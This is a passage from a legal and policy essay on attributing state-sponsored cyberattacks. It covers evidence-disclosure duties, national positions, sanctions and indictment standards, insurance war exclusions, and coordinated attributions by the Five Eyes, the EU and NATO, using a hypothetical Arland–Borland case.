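| China (2025) | "Substantiated facts" | No express legal duty stated |

CCDCOE lists eleven states, including Canada and Germany, that have rejected a duty to publish evidence, and the Czech Republic has since joined them. Germany's position is the most developed. Germany says accusers should, if circumstances permit, try to communicate with the accused state and clarify the allegations, because this makes an attribution more legitimate. But it treats publication as a political choice, generally even when a state takes measures in response. Canada says only that states have no obligation to give the basis for an attribution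 publicly.

Brazil's "must" is stronger than the UN's "should", but Brazil doesn't say who is entitled to see the evidence, so a government could in principle meet Brazil's standard by compiling thorough evidence and keeping it secret.

Russia comes closest to demanding that states publish their evidence. It says that a state should not be publicly held responsible without "necessary technical evidence" being supplied. It also wants the 2015 sentence on substantiation made legally binding, which implicitly concedes that it isn't binding yet. Chen and colleagues found no national position that treats disclosure as a legal duty, and Russia's position does not clearly contradict that finding.

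China's demands have become more specific. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021) did not discuss attribution. In 2025 Wang Lei, the head of China's delegation to the UN working group, asked for the group's final report to require substantiated facts and express concern about "disinformation about attribution" (Wang, *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation and MFA Coordinator*, 2025). He also proposed a UN mechanism for multilateral cooperation on attribution. At the same session he rejected American accusations, saying they were made "without any evidence", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Exercised Right to Reply* (2025).

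China's own practice is less demanding than this suggests. In the same remarks, Wang told the delegates that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state, was really an international ransomware organisation. He cited reports by Chinese cybersecurity institutions, so China, like the governments that accuse it, was asking others to trust bodies it influences.

The working group did not create a duty to disclose evidence. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the earlier expert reports, including the one from 2015, so accusations still "should be substantiated". Its overview also reaffirms that international law applies. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that followed the talks, wrote that the final version dropped agreed language reaffirming this. That claim is too broad, although negotiators may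 have cut similar language elsewhere in the report.

In 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute published a volume on the working group that includes a chapter on the legal debates, *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026). A research volume cannot impose duties on states, and no UN text agreed in 2026 seems to have changed "should" to "must".

Even the International Court might not make a state disclose its evidence. Several governments, including the Dutch and the Czech, say that disclosure becomes relevant once a case reaches the Court. But in the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court did not hold this against it. In the genocide case, Serbia supplied defence council records with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to order complete copies. Secrecy mainly helps the side that does not carry the burden of proof.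 Borland could withhold the order to wipe the registry, which would make Arland's case harder to prove, but if Arland withheld its intercepts, it would have to prove its case without them.

### Evidence that others can check

Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, accepts that a government may keep quiet about an attack for political reasons. But she argues that if it publicly accuses another state, international law should require it to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the charge. She judges sufficiency by whether others can do this and does not propose a fixed amount or type of evidence.

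For Arland, this might mean publishing the hash of the wiping program, the address of the rented server and the dates the attackers used it. A security company in another country could then search its own records for the same program or server. It might find other victims, or find that criminals had rented the same server a week earlier.

Eichensehr sees benefits beyond the individual case. Reliable accusations would give lawyers more evidence of state practice from which to work out customary law. A clear rule for cyber operations could also help settle the law of evidence in other disputes between states, where it is underdeveloped. Companies and research groups, which also publish many accusations, might adopt the same standard.

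Governments object to a rule requiring them to publish evidence mainly because it would reveal sources and methods. If Arland publishes an intercepted message, Borland will change its codes and may arrest an informant. Arland can limit this risk by staying silent, since the rule would apply only to public accusations, or by publishing technical traces without revealing the informant. Attackers can learn from the traces which tools to replace, but other potential victims need the same information to defend themselves.

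This answer works much better for some links in the chain than for others. Outsiders can check whether two programs share code, but they usually cannot check whether Borland's spy chief gave an order, because the only evidence may be the intercept that Arland wants to protect. Under Eichensehr's rule, Arland would have to reveal the intercept, say nothing, or accuse only the people it could publicly connect to the attack. The third choice would often be an improvement, because it would produce more statements like the British one about "North Korean actors" and fewer that blame a government on undisclosed grounds. But a government with excellent secret evidence would sometimes have to say less than it knows.

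The false clues in the 2018 Winter Olympics malware are a good argument for the proposal. Researchers outside government could expose the forged header because they had the malware and could test it. If only one intelligence agency had held the malware, the forgery might have gone undetected for much longer. Cross-checking has limits, though. Several companies examining the same planted clue do not provide independent confirmation, and many states have no companies able to do this work.

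A legal rule would also need somebody to decide whether an accuser had published enough. Eichensehr supports proposals for an international attribution body that would work alongside the many governments, companies and institutes that already investigate attacks. She expects having a variety of investigators to make attributions more useful. That is plausible, but without a court or a body with recognised authority, Arland and Borland would probably just disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient.

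### Where European and Chinese lawyers disagree

Chen and colleagues wrote their 2025 report as two teams, one European and one Chinese, and recorded where they disagreed. Both teams say a state should not have to prove its innocence when an attack came from its infrastructure, which is consistent with the *Corfu Channel* judgment. They disagree about what obligations the accuser has outside court.

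The Chinese team thinks that whoever makes a claim must prove it, even in a dispute that never reaches a judge. The commentary to the Articles, which the team cites, gives this view some support by placing the onus in a bilateral dispute "in principle on the claimant State". The European team accepts a general expectation that accusers will substantiate their claims, but would apply the burden of proof, as a technical rule, only in courts and other third-party procedures. In practice the difference may be small, because the victim normally collects the evidence in either case.

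The European and Chinese teams' disagreement over unilateral responses matters more. The European team thinks that international law sets no specific standard of evidence for a state that takes a countermeasure or acts in self-defence without going to court, and that the state runs the risk of being wrong. The Chinese team thinks that the state must first reach some threshold of proof, but is unsure whether anybody can define it.

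Suppose Arland disables Borland's servers on little more than a hunch, and Borland turns out to be guilty. On the European view, Arland acted recklessly, but its weak evidence does not make the countermeasure unlawful. On the Chinese view, Arland acted without the proof it needed. The Czech and German requirement of sufficient certainty or confidence seems closer to the Chinese view, although neither government says what would happen to a state that guessed correctly.

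The teams also disagree about evidence that a state obtained unlawfully, for instance by breaking into foreign servers. The Chinese team relies on the principle of good faith and would in principle exclude such evidence, even from a public accusation. It adds that a response based on such evidence should not count as lawful, because a state should not profit from its own wrong. The European team holds that Arland would be responsible for an unlawful break-in, but that its attribution could still be correct and its countermeasure lawful.

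The *Corfu Channel* case favours the Europeans, since the Court condemned the minesweeping but still used the recovered mines as evidence. The case does not settle the matter, because admitting evidence in court does not decide what a state may do on its own. The Chinese team also has a fair point that if unlawfully obtained evidence is always usable, states can use accusations as an excuse for more hacking.

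Excluding evidence obtained through unlawful hacking would make it much safer for a state to hack through proxies. Evidence from inside an attacker's network can show who gave the instructions, which the traces on a victim's machines rarely do. The rule would also be hard to apply, because governments disagree about when breaking into a foreign server is unlawful. Britain, given its view of sovereignty, might see no violation where most of its allies would.

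The Chinese team also warns that accusing a state without showing the evidence makes errors more likely and could lead to unjustified countermeasures or force. It accepts, however, that a false accusation that leads to neither may not be a wrongful act in itself. If so, the only consequence for Arland of accusing the wrong country at a press conference would be damage to its reputation.

### Are the rules vague by choice?

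Some international lawyers now argue that the law has remained vague because influential states, above all the United States and Britain, want it to. They see the absence of formal legal accusations as a strategy rather than a result of settled doctrine. In 2020, Eichensehr criticized American, British, French and Dutch efforts to block legal rules on evidence as shortsighted.

The published positions partly support this. Governments that regularly accuse others have been careful to say that they have no obligation to disclose their evidence. The United States describes a state as its own judge, a position that suits a country with excellent intelligence. A fixed standard would restrict American accusations, and other governments could apply the same standard when accusing American agencies.

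However, the law of evidence between states was poorly developed long before cyber operations existed. The International Court of Justice has had several chances to clarify it, and the same four governments could hardly have stopped it from doing so. Protecting informants is also a real concern, even when withholding evidence is convenient for a government.

Russia and China have their own interest in the rules they propose. A duty to publish technical evidence would fall most heavily on the governments that accuse them, and a UN mechanism based on cooperation might give accused states influence over the findings. They also benefit from the current lack of an agreed standard, which lets an accused state dismiss any evidence as insufficient. A court could decide what evidence is sufficient in a particular case, but only if the accused state agreed to appear before it.

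## What indictments, seizures and sanctions have to prove

Borland can stay out of the International Court of Justice by withholding its consent, but it cannot stop Arland's prosecutors and ministers from acting. They can charge the four programmers who wiped the land registry, seize the web addresses the programmers used, or freeze their employer's money. Arland's law sets how much proof each step needs. Because these measures target people, companies and property, Arland does not have to prove that Borland is responsible under international law.

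The thresholds in the United States, Britain and the EU differ widely, as do the chances that anyone will contest the decision. The last row concerns private insurance contracts, which can also depend on who carried out an attack.

| Instrument | Who decides | What the evidence must establish | Target | Chance of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal charge | A judge or a grand jury | Probable cause | People and companies | Low while the accused stay abroad |
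| US seizure warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Domains, servers, money | Low, because an owner would have to come forward |
| US conviction | A jury, unless the accused pleads guilty | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | People and companies | Certain at a trial, but trials are rare |
| US sanctions | The Treasury | Reason to believe that the target meets the criteria | People and organisations | Low, and courts defer to the Treasury |
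| UK sanctions | A minister | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement | People and organisations | Low, and courts give ministers wide latitude |
| EU sanctions | The Council, unanimously | A sufficiently solid factual basis, if the target sues | People and organisations | Common in other sanctions regimes, but apparently no judgment yet on a cyber listing |
| Insurance exclusion | The insurer, then a court or arbitrator | Usually that the exclusion more likely than not applies | A policyholder's claim | High when the loss is large |

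### Charges, and the trials that seldom follow

Probable cause means roughly a fair probability that someone committed a crime, or that property is connected with one. The US Supreme Court has called it "not a high bar". The accused usually has no say at this stage, because a judge reads an agent's affidavit or a grand jury of citizens hears only from prosecutors.

Agents don't have to disclose everything they know in an affidavit, so a thin one may leave out good evidence. In its case against Genesis Market, a criminal website, the FBI submitted an affidavit "intended to show merely" that there was enough probable cause for a warrant. *Affidavit of FBI SA Spiro Fokas* uses the same phrase about a man accused of carrying information to China's Ministry of State Security.

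A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Arland's analysts put the chance that the four employees wiped the registry at 90%. That would be more than enough to charge them, but a jury that saw a 10% chance they were innocent should acquit.

Even a conviction may prove little about a government, because state involvement is not an element of most hacking offences. In an affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, an agent described Chinese state-sponsored hackers targeting American infrastructure. But the suspected offences were damage to a protected computer and conspiracy, and neither requires proof that a state was involved. Economic espionage comes closer, since prosecutors must prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but they don't have to prove that the government ordered it.

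One American offence, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, does require something like the "direction or control" of Article 8. But the statute covers only people who agree to operate within the United States under that government's direction or control, so it doesn't apply to a hacker working from Nanjing.

Trials of state hackers are rare because China, Russia and North Korea do not hand over their citizens. Even when American officials catch someone, a guilty plea may keep the evidence from being tested at trial. Karim Baratov, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in 2017 to hacking email accounts for officers of Russia's security service. Prosecutors never had to prove the officers' role to a jury, and the United States could not arrest the officers.

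### The QTFY seizure

On 26 August 2026, American officials announced that they had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. Their announcement, *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored* (US Department of Justice, 2026), blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY, whose members worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company.

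QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected them automatically, according to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ* (Greig, 2026). QTRouter then sent the hackers' traffic through the infected devices, so an attack seemed to come from another country or from the victim's own area. An FBI official said the group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries.

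To seize a domain, agents have to show probable cause to believe that the law allows the government to confiscate it. When the FBI (2023) applied to seize domains managed by Tucows, a registration company, it cited confiscation statutes and suspected offences of money laundering and computer damage, but it did not have to identify a state. If an owner contests a later civil forfeiture, the government has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Few hackers are likely to identify themselves in an American court to recover a domain.

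Domain seizures also work without an arrest (The Next Web, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, 2026), which matters when the suspects are beyond the reach of American courts.

The FBI affidavit in the QTFY case includes more about the Chinese state than a seizure required. The news site The Bureau reports that the FBI agent cited payments from the Ministry of State Security to the Nanjing company as a sign that the company hacked for Beijing. Some of the hackers were former soldiers who used their military connections to win contracts for offensive operations. Greig adds that the platforms' main users were the ministry and the Chinese army.

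If these allegations are true, they are better evidence of a link to a government than the published evidence about Chosun Expo. But China's legal responsibility would depend on who carried out each intrusion. If army or ministry officers used QTRouter themselves, China would be responsible under Article 4. If the company's employees did the hacking, payment alone would not make China responsible under Article 8, though a contract to break into a named target might count as an instruction. The term "state-sponsored" covers both situations, as well as one in which a company chose its own targets and sold the results.

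Two days after the announcement, the department corrected it. The original text listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the Justice Department itself, the Department of Energy, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) "among the victims". The new version called them "among the targets". The department explained that the affidavit had described all of the agencies as targets but only some as compromised (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*).

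The affidavit alleged intrusions in September 2024 at three Energy Department laboratories, the NIH, a health agency and an American maker of security devices. An attempt on NASA failed because the agency had already patched the software. In a separate advisory, the FBI and its partners described a failed attempt on the Senate in March 2026.

The correction didn't change who was accused or invalidate the seizure, but it suggests that the affidavit is more trustworthy than the press office's release. An agent swears to the affidavit and a judge reads it. The Next Web observed that most people who read the first version would never see the corrected one.

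China had already rejected the whole announcement. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian as saying the announcement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". Lin also accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center. "Lacks evidence" is too strong, since a sworn affidavit was public by then. But an affidavit mostly summarises evidence that outsiders cannot examine, and Lin's quoted remarks don't address the alleged payments.

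### American and British sanctions

The US Treasury can freeze a foreigner's assets without charging anyone. A 2015 executive order, since amended, covers people responsible for or complicit in cyber activity from abroad that significantly threatens American national security, foreign policy or the economy. Treasury officials need "reason to believe" that a target meets the criteria. They may rely on hearsay, press reports and classified intelligence, and a court reviewing the decision asks mainly whether the record reasonably supports it. In 2018 the Treasury used a separate North Korea programme to sanction Park Jin Hyok and Chosun Expo on the day prosecutors unsealed the charges against him.

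The best-known successful challenge to American cyber sanctions, over Tornado Cash, was about law rather than evidence. North Korean hackers had used the service to launder cryptocurrency. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block its self-executing code, because nobody could own or alter that code and it therefore wasn't property.

Britain's standard is lower, at least on paper. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 and the cyber regulations made under it, a minister must have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a person is or has been involved in harmful cyber activity, and must consider the designation appropriate to the purpose of the sanctions. In an older case about arrest, a judge described suspicion as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". The grounds must still be reasonable, so a hunch is not enough, but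 the minister need not think that involvement is more likely than not.

A British minister can also rely on another government's decision to sanction someone. If the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already done so, an urgent procedure lets the minister designate that person temporarily, for 56 days at first, without separate grounds for suspicion. When several governments sanction the same hacker, therefore, only one of them may have assessed the evidence. AFP's *EU, UK hit Russia with joint sanctions over cyber attacks* (2026) reported the joint EU and British sanctions of July 2026. These needed approval from two authorities with different tests, but the two approvals alone don't show how much evidence each authority had of its own.

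People under British sanctions can ask the minister to reconsider and then go to the High Court, but they are unlikely to succeed. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the sanctions on Eugene Shvidler, a businessman associated with the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich, by four votes to one. That case was about whether the sanctions were proportionate, so it doesn't settle how much evidence a minister needs to sanction someone for hacking.

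### Whom the EU can list

EU cyber sanctions rest on two texts from May 2019. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) freezes the assets of those listed and forbids anyone under EU jurisdiction to make funds available to them. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) adds a travel ban and requires member states to agree unanimously in the Council on every name.

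Under Article 3 of the Regulation, the Council can list:

- people and organisations responsible for a cyber-attack or an attempted one;
- those who provide financial, technical or material support, or who are involved in other ways, such as planning, directing or encouraging an attack, or facilitating it "by action or omission";
- anyone associated with either of these groups.

This list includes much conduct that would not be enough to attribute an act to a state. If Arland were an EU member, a Borlandian official who paid Heron, the imaginary hacking group, or encouraged it to attack could be sanctioned, but neither the payment nor the encouragement would make the attack Borland's act under Article 8. The looser test is easier to defend here because the official suffers the consequences personally, though "associated" could cover people with only a remote connection to any hacking. The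 Regulation applies to persons, entities and bodies, so whether it could ever apply to an AI system is a separate question.

The attack must come from outside the EU, at least in part, and have a "significant effect". Any one of several factors can count towards that: the disruption, the number of people or member states affected, the economic loss, the attacker's gain, or the amount or sensitivity of the data taken. There is no minimum sum or number of victims. A three-week land registry outage would probably qualify because of the economic disruption, even if it affected only one member state.

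Failed attempts also count if they could have had a significant effect. The Council listed Alexey Minin, one of four Russian military intelligence officers who tried and failed in 2018 to break into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. An EU case over QTFY would therefore have depended less on the difference between "victims" and "targets", but the Council would still have had to explain what harm a failed attempt could have done.

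None of this amounts to formally blaming a government. In recital 9 of the Decision, part of its introductory explanation, the Council of the European Union distinguished sanctions from "the attribution of responsibility for cyber-attacks to a third State". The Regulation's recitals don't contain this sentence, although it is often associated with the Regulation. eucrim's *New Sanctioning Regime against External Cyber-Attacks* explains that attribution remains a sovereign political decision made case by case.

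Poli and Sommario (2023) note that the EU's cyber sanctions cannot target foreign governments, unlike its other sanctions regimes that apply to a type of conduct rather than to one country. The distinction is less clear in practice. In 2020 the Council listed a unit of the GRU and cited Minin's work for the GRU among its reasons for listing him. If he was acting in his official capacity, those facts would be enough to attribute the attempt to Russia under Article 4, despite the recital's disclaimer.

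The disclaimer makes a difference in other listings. American prosecutors charged Zhang Shilong in 2018 with hacking in association with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. When the Council listed him in 2020, it cited the malware he had developed and tested, his employer and his links to the hacking group APT10, but did not mention the Chinese state. A member state unsure about Beijing's role could agree to sanction Zhang without taking a position on it.

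### How EU courts check a listing

The standard of proof comes from the EU courts, chiefly from a 2013 judgment about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had listed for alleged links to terrorism. The Regulation does not set one, but it requires the Council to publish its reasons, notify the people concerned, consider their observations and review the list at least once a year.

Under that judgment, a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the person contests the reasons for the listing, the Council has to prove them, and the person does not have to prove innocence. Judges check whether the evidence supports the facts alleged, not just whether the reasons sound plausible. One well-founded reason is enough if it could justify the listing alone. The Council need not hand over its whole file, and the court can examine secret material. If the Council withholds that material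 from the judges too, they have to decide without it.

This review is more thorough than the American or British one, and applicants sometimes win. Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026) reported in September that the General Court had annulled two decisions to keep Oleg Tkach on the EU's list. Tkach remained listed, probably because the Council had renewed the listing in the meantime. Law360's *Roman Abramovich Loses 3rd EU Sanctions Challenge* reported that Abramovich lost his third challenge that month. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union only on points of law, so the General Court's findings of fact are normally final.

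EU judges have also refused to accept the character of a government as a substitute for evidence about a particular company. Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026) reported a ruling that Russia's autocratic system was not enough to justify freezing the assets of companies linked to the country. That was not a cyber case, but similar reasoning would make it harder for the Council to defend listing a Chinese security firm mainly because such firms cannot easily refuse their government.

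No EU court seems to have ruled on a cyber listing by late 2026, perhaps because a GRU officer who has no assets in the EU and doesn't travel there would gain little by suing. So nobody knows how judges would treat the usual forensic evidence. Gao Qiang, who was listed with Zhang, is on the list partly because of his "association with APT10 command and control infrastructure". If Gao sued, the Council would have to produce concrete evidence, such as records connecting him to a server, and a member state's intelligence agency might prefer losing the case to disclosing them.

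The Council of the European Union can correct weak reasons for a sanctions listing before anyone challenges it in court. On 11 May 2026 it updated the reasons for four people and one entity, according to *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026), a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. The accompanying decision renewed the measures until 18 May 2027, and eight countries outside the EU said they would follow it, as The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) reported. A 2024 update covered six people and two entities. Such changes may only bring old entries up to date, but they matter legally because a court examines the reasons in the decision being challenged.

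### When an insurer relies on the accusation

A victim can also lose insurance coverage when a government blames a state for the attack. Policies have long excluded war, and after the NotPetya attack of 2017 several insurers argued that the exclusion covered a cyber operation by the Russian military. The American and British governments had publicly blamed Russia in February 2018.

The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for its losses from the NotPetya attack. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to commercial customers, whoever was behind it, so it did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. The remaining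 insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled its NotPetya dispute with the insurer Zurich in 2022.

The insurers had a government accusation, but their contracts did not let them refuse payment on that basis, so the industry rewrote the contracts. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there, had published model clauses in 2021. Under these clauses, attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers were located was the "primary but not exclusive" factor in deciding whether a state was responsible. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and withhold payment.

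The association softened this in 2023, and the revised clauses still seem to be the market's main models. In one set, the insurer keeps the burden of proof, and both sides consider any available "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official attribution. Another set leaves out the attribution paragraph, so the ordinary rules of evidence apply. These clauses exclude a claim only if the operation is attributable to a state and is also part of a war or, depending on the version, does grave enough damage to a state's essential services or security.

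Suppose an attack from Borland shuts down most of Arland's hospitals, Arland's foreign minister blames Borland at a press conference, and one hospital claims on its insurance policy. The minister's statement could not justify a countermeasure against Borland, but it might help the insurer refuse the claim. The hospital could answer that the minister showed no evidence, or had blamed only "Borlandian actors". Since the 2023 clauses apply to operations by a state, at its direction or under its control, the dispute might depend on what "control" means. A commercial court would start with the contract and need not adopt the *Nicaragua* test, so it could find that Borland controlled the attack under the policy even if the International Court of Justice would not. A government that expects such disputes has another reason to choose its words carefully, or to delay an accusation until insurers have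 paid its own companies.

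## How the Five Eyes, the EU and NATO attribute together

An accusation is harder to word when several governments have to agree on it. Suppose Arland asks its allies to help it blame Borland for wiping the land registry. One ally, whose specialists helped examine the wiped machines, signs a joint report with Arland. Another has its own analysts check Arland's file, then announces that it agrees. A third condemns Borland because it trusts Arland, without having seen any evidence. Six months later, an alliance they all belong to mentions the accusation in a statement. Newspapers could count all of these as countries blaming Borland, although only two of the allies examined any evidence.

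### Signing, supporting and endorsing later

All the agencies that co-author an advisory vouch for its text and its finding, but some may not have gathered any of the evidence. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries published advisory AA26-281A, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). All of its evidence came from FBI investigations.

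A government can issue its own statement supporting another government's finding. In December 2017, the American official who blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined in denouncing North Korea. The amount of work behind such support varies. When the United States and Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya two months later, Australia said it had relied on advice from its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with those two allies. New Zealand mainly cited its partners' conclusions and supported them. Outsiders can tell from Australia's wording that a separate group of analysts agreed, but not whether those analysts had any evidence of their own.

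Endorsement can also come much later. In July 2025, NATO declared that its members "recognise" that Estonia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had recently attributed cyber activity to Russia's GRU (NATO, 2025). France had made its accusation in April, and Estonia the previous September. NATO also recalled German and Czech accusations from 2024 and added that the same hackers had targeted Romania. According to Arab News' *NATO and EU condemn Russia's cyber and hybrid attacks* (2025), the EU also declared full solidarity that day with Britain, which had just sanctioned more than 20 Russian spies, hackers and agencies.

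### What the verbs commit a government to

No treaty defines the verbs in these statements, and governments sometimes use them loosely. But if the verbs are read literally, an ally of Arland commits itself to quite different things depending on which one it uses.

| What the ally announces | What it commits itself to |
|---|---|
| "We attribute the attack to Borland" | The claim that Borland did it |
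| "Our agencies assess that Borland very likely did it" | The same claim as its own analysts' conclusion, with room for error |
| "We condemn Borland's attack" | Disapproval, and by implication the claim that Borland did it |
| "We condemn the attack on Arland" | Disapproval |
| "We recognise that Arland has attributed the attack to Borland" | The fact that Arland made the accusation, with a strong hint of agreement |
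| "We take note of Arland's statement" | The fact that Arland made a statement |
| "We stand with Arland" | Support for the victim |

Whether an ally's statement accuses a state can depend more on the object of the verb than on the verb itself. An ally that condemns "Borland's attack" has accused Borland, but condemning "the attack on Arland" accuses no one, even in strong language.

None of these sentences is a legal attribution, but they may still have legal consequences. A government that has publicly attributed an attack to Borland's army would find it awkward to argue in a later lawsuit that the army wasn't involved, while one that only took note of Arland's statement could still argue either way.

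### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose agencies have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War. Each member decides for itself whether to accuse another state, and other countries often join their accusations.

The five governments made separate statements about NotPetya. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the military was almost certainly responsible. Australia blamed "Russian state sponsored actors". Canada's signals intelligence agency assessed only that "actors in Russia" had developed the malware. If the British and American statements are right, Russia is legally responsible, but the Canadian statement would also be true if the developers were criminals with no connection to the government.

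More recently, Five Eyes agencies have often published joint technical advisories, in which all signatories accept one description of the hackers. This shows unity, but readers can no longer tell which government was less sure.

| Accusation | Evidence published with it | Link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, December 2017 | Very little; the detailed affidavit against Park Jin Hyok came nine months later | From "North Korean actors" to North Korea itself |
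| NotPetya, February 2018 | Almost none; an American indictment followed in 2020 | From "actors in Russia" to the Russian military |
| Intrusions into telecoms networks, August 2025 | Techniques and traces from investigations in several countries | Chinese "state-sponsored" |
| Email theft, July 2026 | A description of the exploit and a custom-built tool | Russian "state-supported" |
| Advisory AA26-281A, October 2026 | Tools, methods and about 40 pages of traces from FBI investigations | "Chinese government-linked" |

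The August 2025 advisory concerned hackers who had broken into telecoms companies and other important networks on several continents. CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks, announced it with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners (CISA, 2025). Agencies from 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and Poland, signed it. They drew on investigations in several countries up to July 2025, so at least some partners probably contributed their own findings.

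The agencies also named three Chinese companies that they said supplied products and services to China's army and Ministry of State Security. They wrote only that the hackers' activity "overlaps" with what security companies had reported about a group called Salt Typhoon, which leaves open whether the governments and the security companies were describing exactly the same people.

On 23 July 2026, the NSA (2026) and its partners described a Russian campaign against users of Zimbra, a webmail program. The hackers, known as Laundry Bear, sent emails that ran malicious code when somebody viewed them in a vulnerable version of Zimbra. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the code tried to copy the last 90 days of the victim's email, along with passwords and contact lists. The NSA presented the signatories, who included both Dutch intelligence services, as "authoring and co-sealing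 agencies". An agency that co-seals an advisory adds its official seal to a text that others may have written. The signatories appear in one list, so a reader can't tell which agencies wrote the advisory and which only added their seals.

The hackers' identity is not fully settled, despite the number of seals. The Record reports that in March 2026 the security company Seqrite attributed a similar Zimbra campaign, with medium confidence, to Fancy Bear, a group that Western governments place within the GRU. The Dutch services, which first publicly described Laundry Bear in 2025, had acknowledged similarities between the two groups but treated them as separate. The distinction matters for legal attribution because the GRU is a state organ, while a group with some state support may not be.

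AA26-281A contains more evidence but makes a weaker claim about the state. In it, the FBI and its co-authors describe the Integrity Technology Group as a company "with links to the Chinese government" that enables hackers to break into networks. IntelFusions' *Seven nations expose Chinese firm fueling global email theft* (2026) reports that the company's staff also carry out intrusions and that the activity resembles that of a group called Flax Typhoon, although the advisory warns that the match is not one to one. The NCSC and its partners had already named the company in September 2024 as the controller of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that Flax Typhoon used. Britain sanctioned the company in December 2025.

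Outsiders can check the 40 pages of traces in AA26-281A against their own records, but the traces don't show whether anyone in Beijing gave orders. The agencies publish advisories mainly to help defenders, so they include what identifies an intrusion but withhold most of what identifies a government. None of the terms "state-sponsored", "state-supported" and "government-linked" has a fixed legal meaning, though they might describe three degrees of involvement. A government-linked company could be anything from an intelligence service's front to an ordinary contractor with one ministry among its customers.

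### How 27 governments agree on an accusation

The EU responds to cyber operations through its Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, which member states adopted in 2017. It contains the diplomatic measures they can take jointly, from private talks with another government to public statements and sanctions. Most of these don't require the EU to attribute an operation to a state. If Arland were a member, the EU could ask Borland to help stop an attack without claiming that Borland was behind it.

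In the EU, attribution is up to the member states. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member, and the intelligence belongs to national services that are unlikely to let officials in Brussels decide when to reveal it. But the EU can help its members make accusations jointly, which its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), calls "coordinated attribution".

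To attribute an operation together, EU member states have to pool some of what they know. The EU's Intelligence and Situation Centre has no informants or listening stations of its own. It writes assessments for the members' diplomats from open sources and from reports that national services choose to send. National cyber response teams exchange technical data through a separate network. A government that wants the others to join an accusation must share enough to persuade them, but it may brief them rather than hand over the raw intelligence. An assessment that reaches all 27 capitals could therefore draw on six national services or just one, and many readers wouldn't know which.

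When the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, issues a declaration on behalf of the EU, all 27 governments must first agree to the wording. Any of them can hold out for vaguer or weaker language, perhaps because it doubts the evidence or wants to protect its trade with the accused state. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason led to cautious wording.

In February 2018 Britain, then still an EU member, blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Two months later EU ministers condemned the malicious use of technology in WannaCry and NotPetya without naming Russia or North Korea. In July 2021, when the United States and Britain accused state-backed Chinese hackers of breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers, the EU said the activity had come "from the territory of China". That wording places the hackers in China but doesn't connect them to its government. In May 2022 the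 member states agreed to blame Russia directly for disabling a satellite network about an hour before its army invaded Ukraine.

NATO has the same difficulty with 32 members, since its council decides by consensus. In the Exchange case, NATO acknowledged that allies such as Canada, Britain and the United States had held China responsible, but did not join them in the accusation.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

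On 29 December 2025, in freezing, snowy weather, hackers sabotaged equipment at energy sites across Poland. A month later, the national response team, CERT Polska, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which compares the attacks to arson because the hackers only wanted to destroy.

The hackers entered the wind and solar farms through firewalls that accepted logins from the internet without a second form of identification. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. On one type of controller, the hackers installed corrupted software that made it restart endlessly. They also reset the firewalls, which left investigators without complete logs from any of them.

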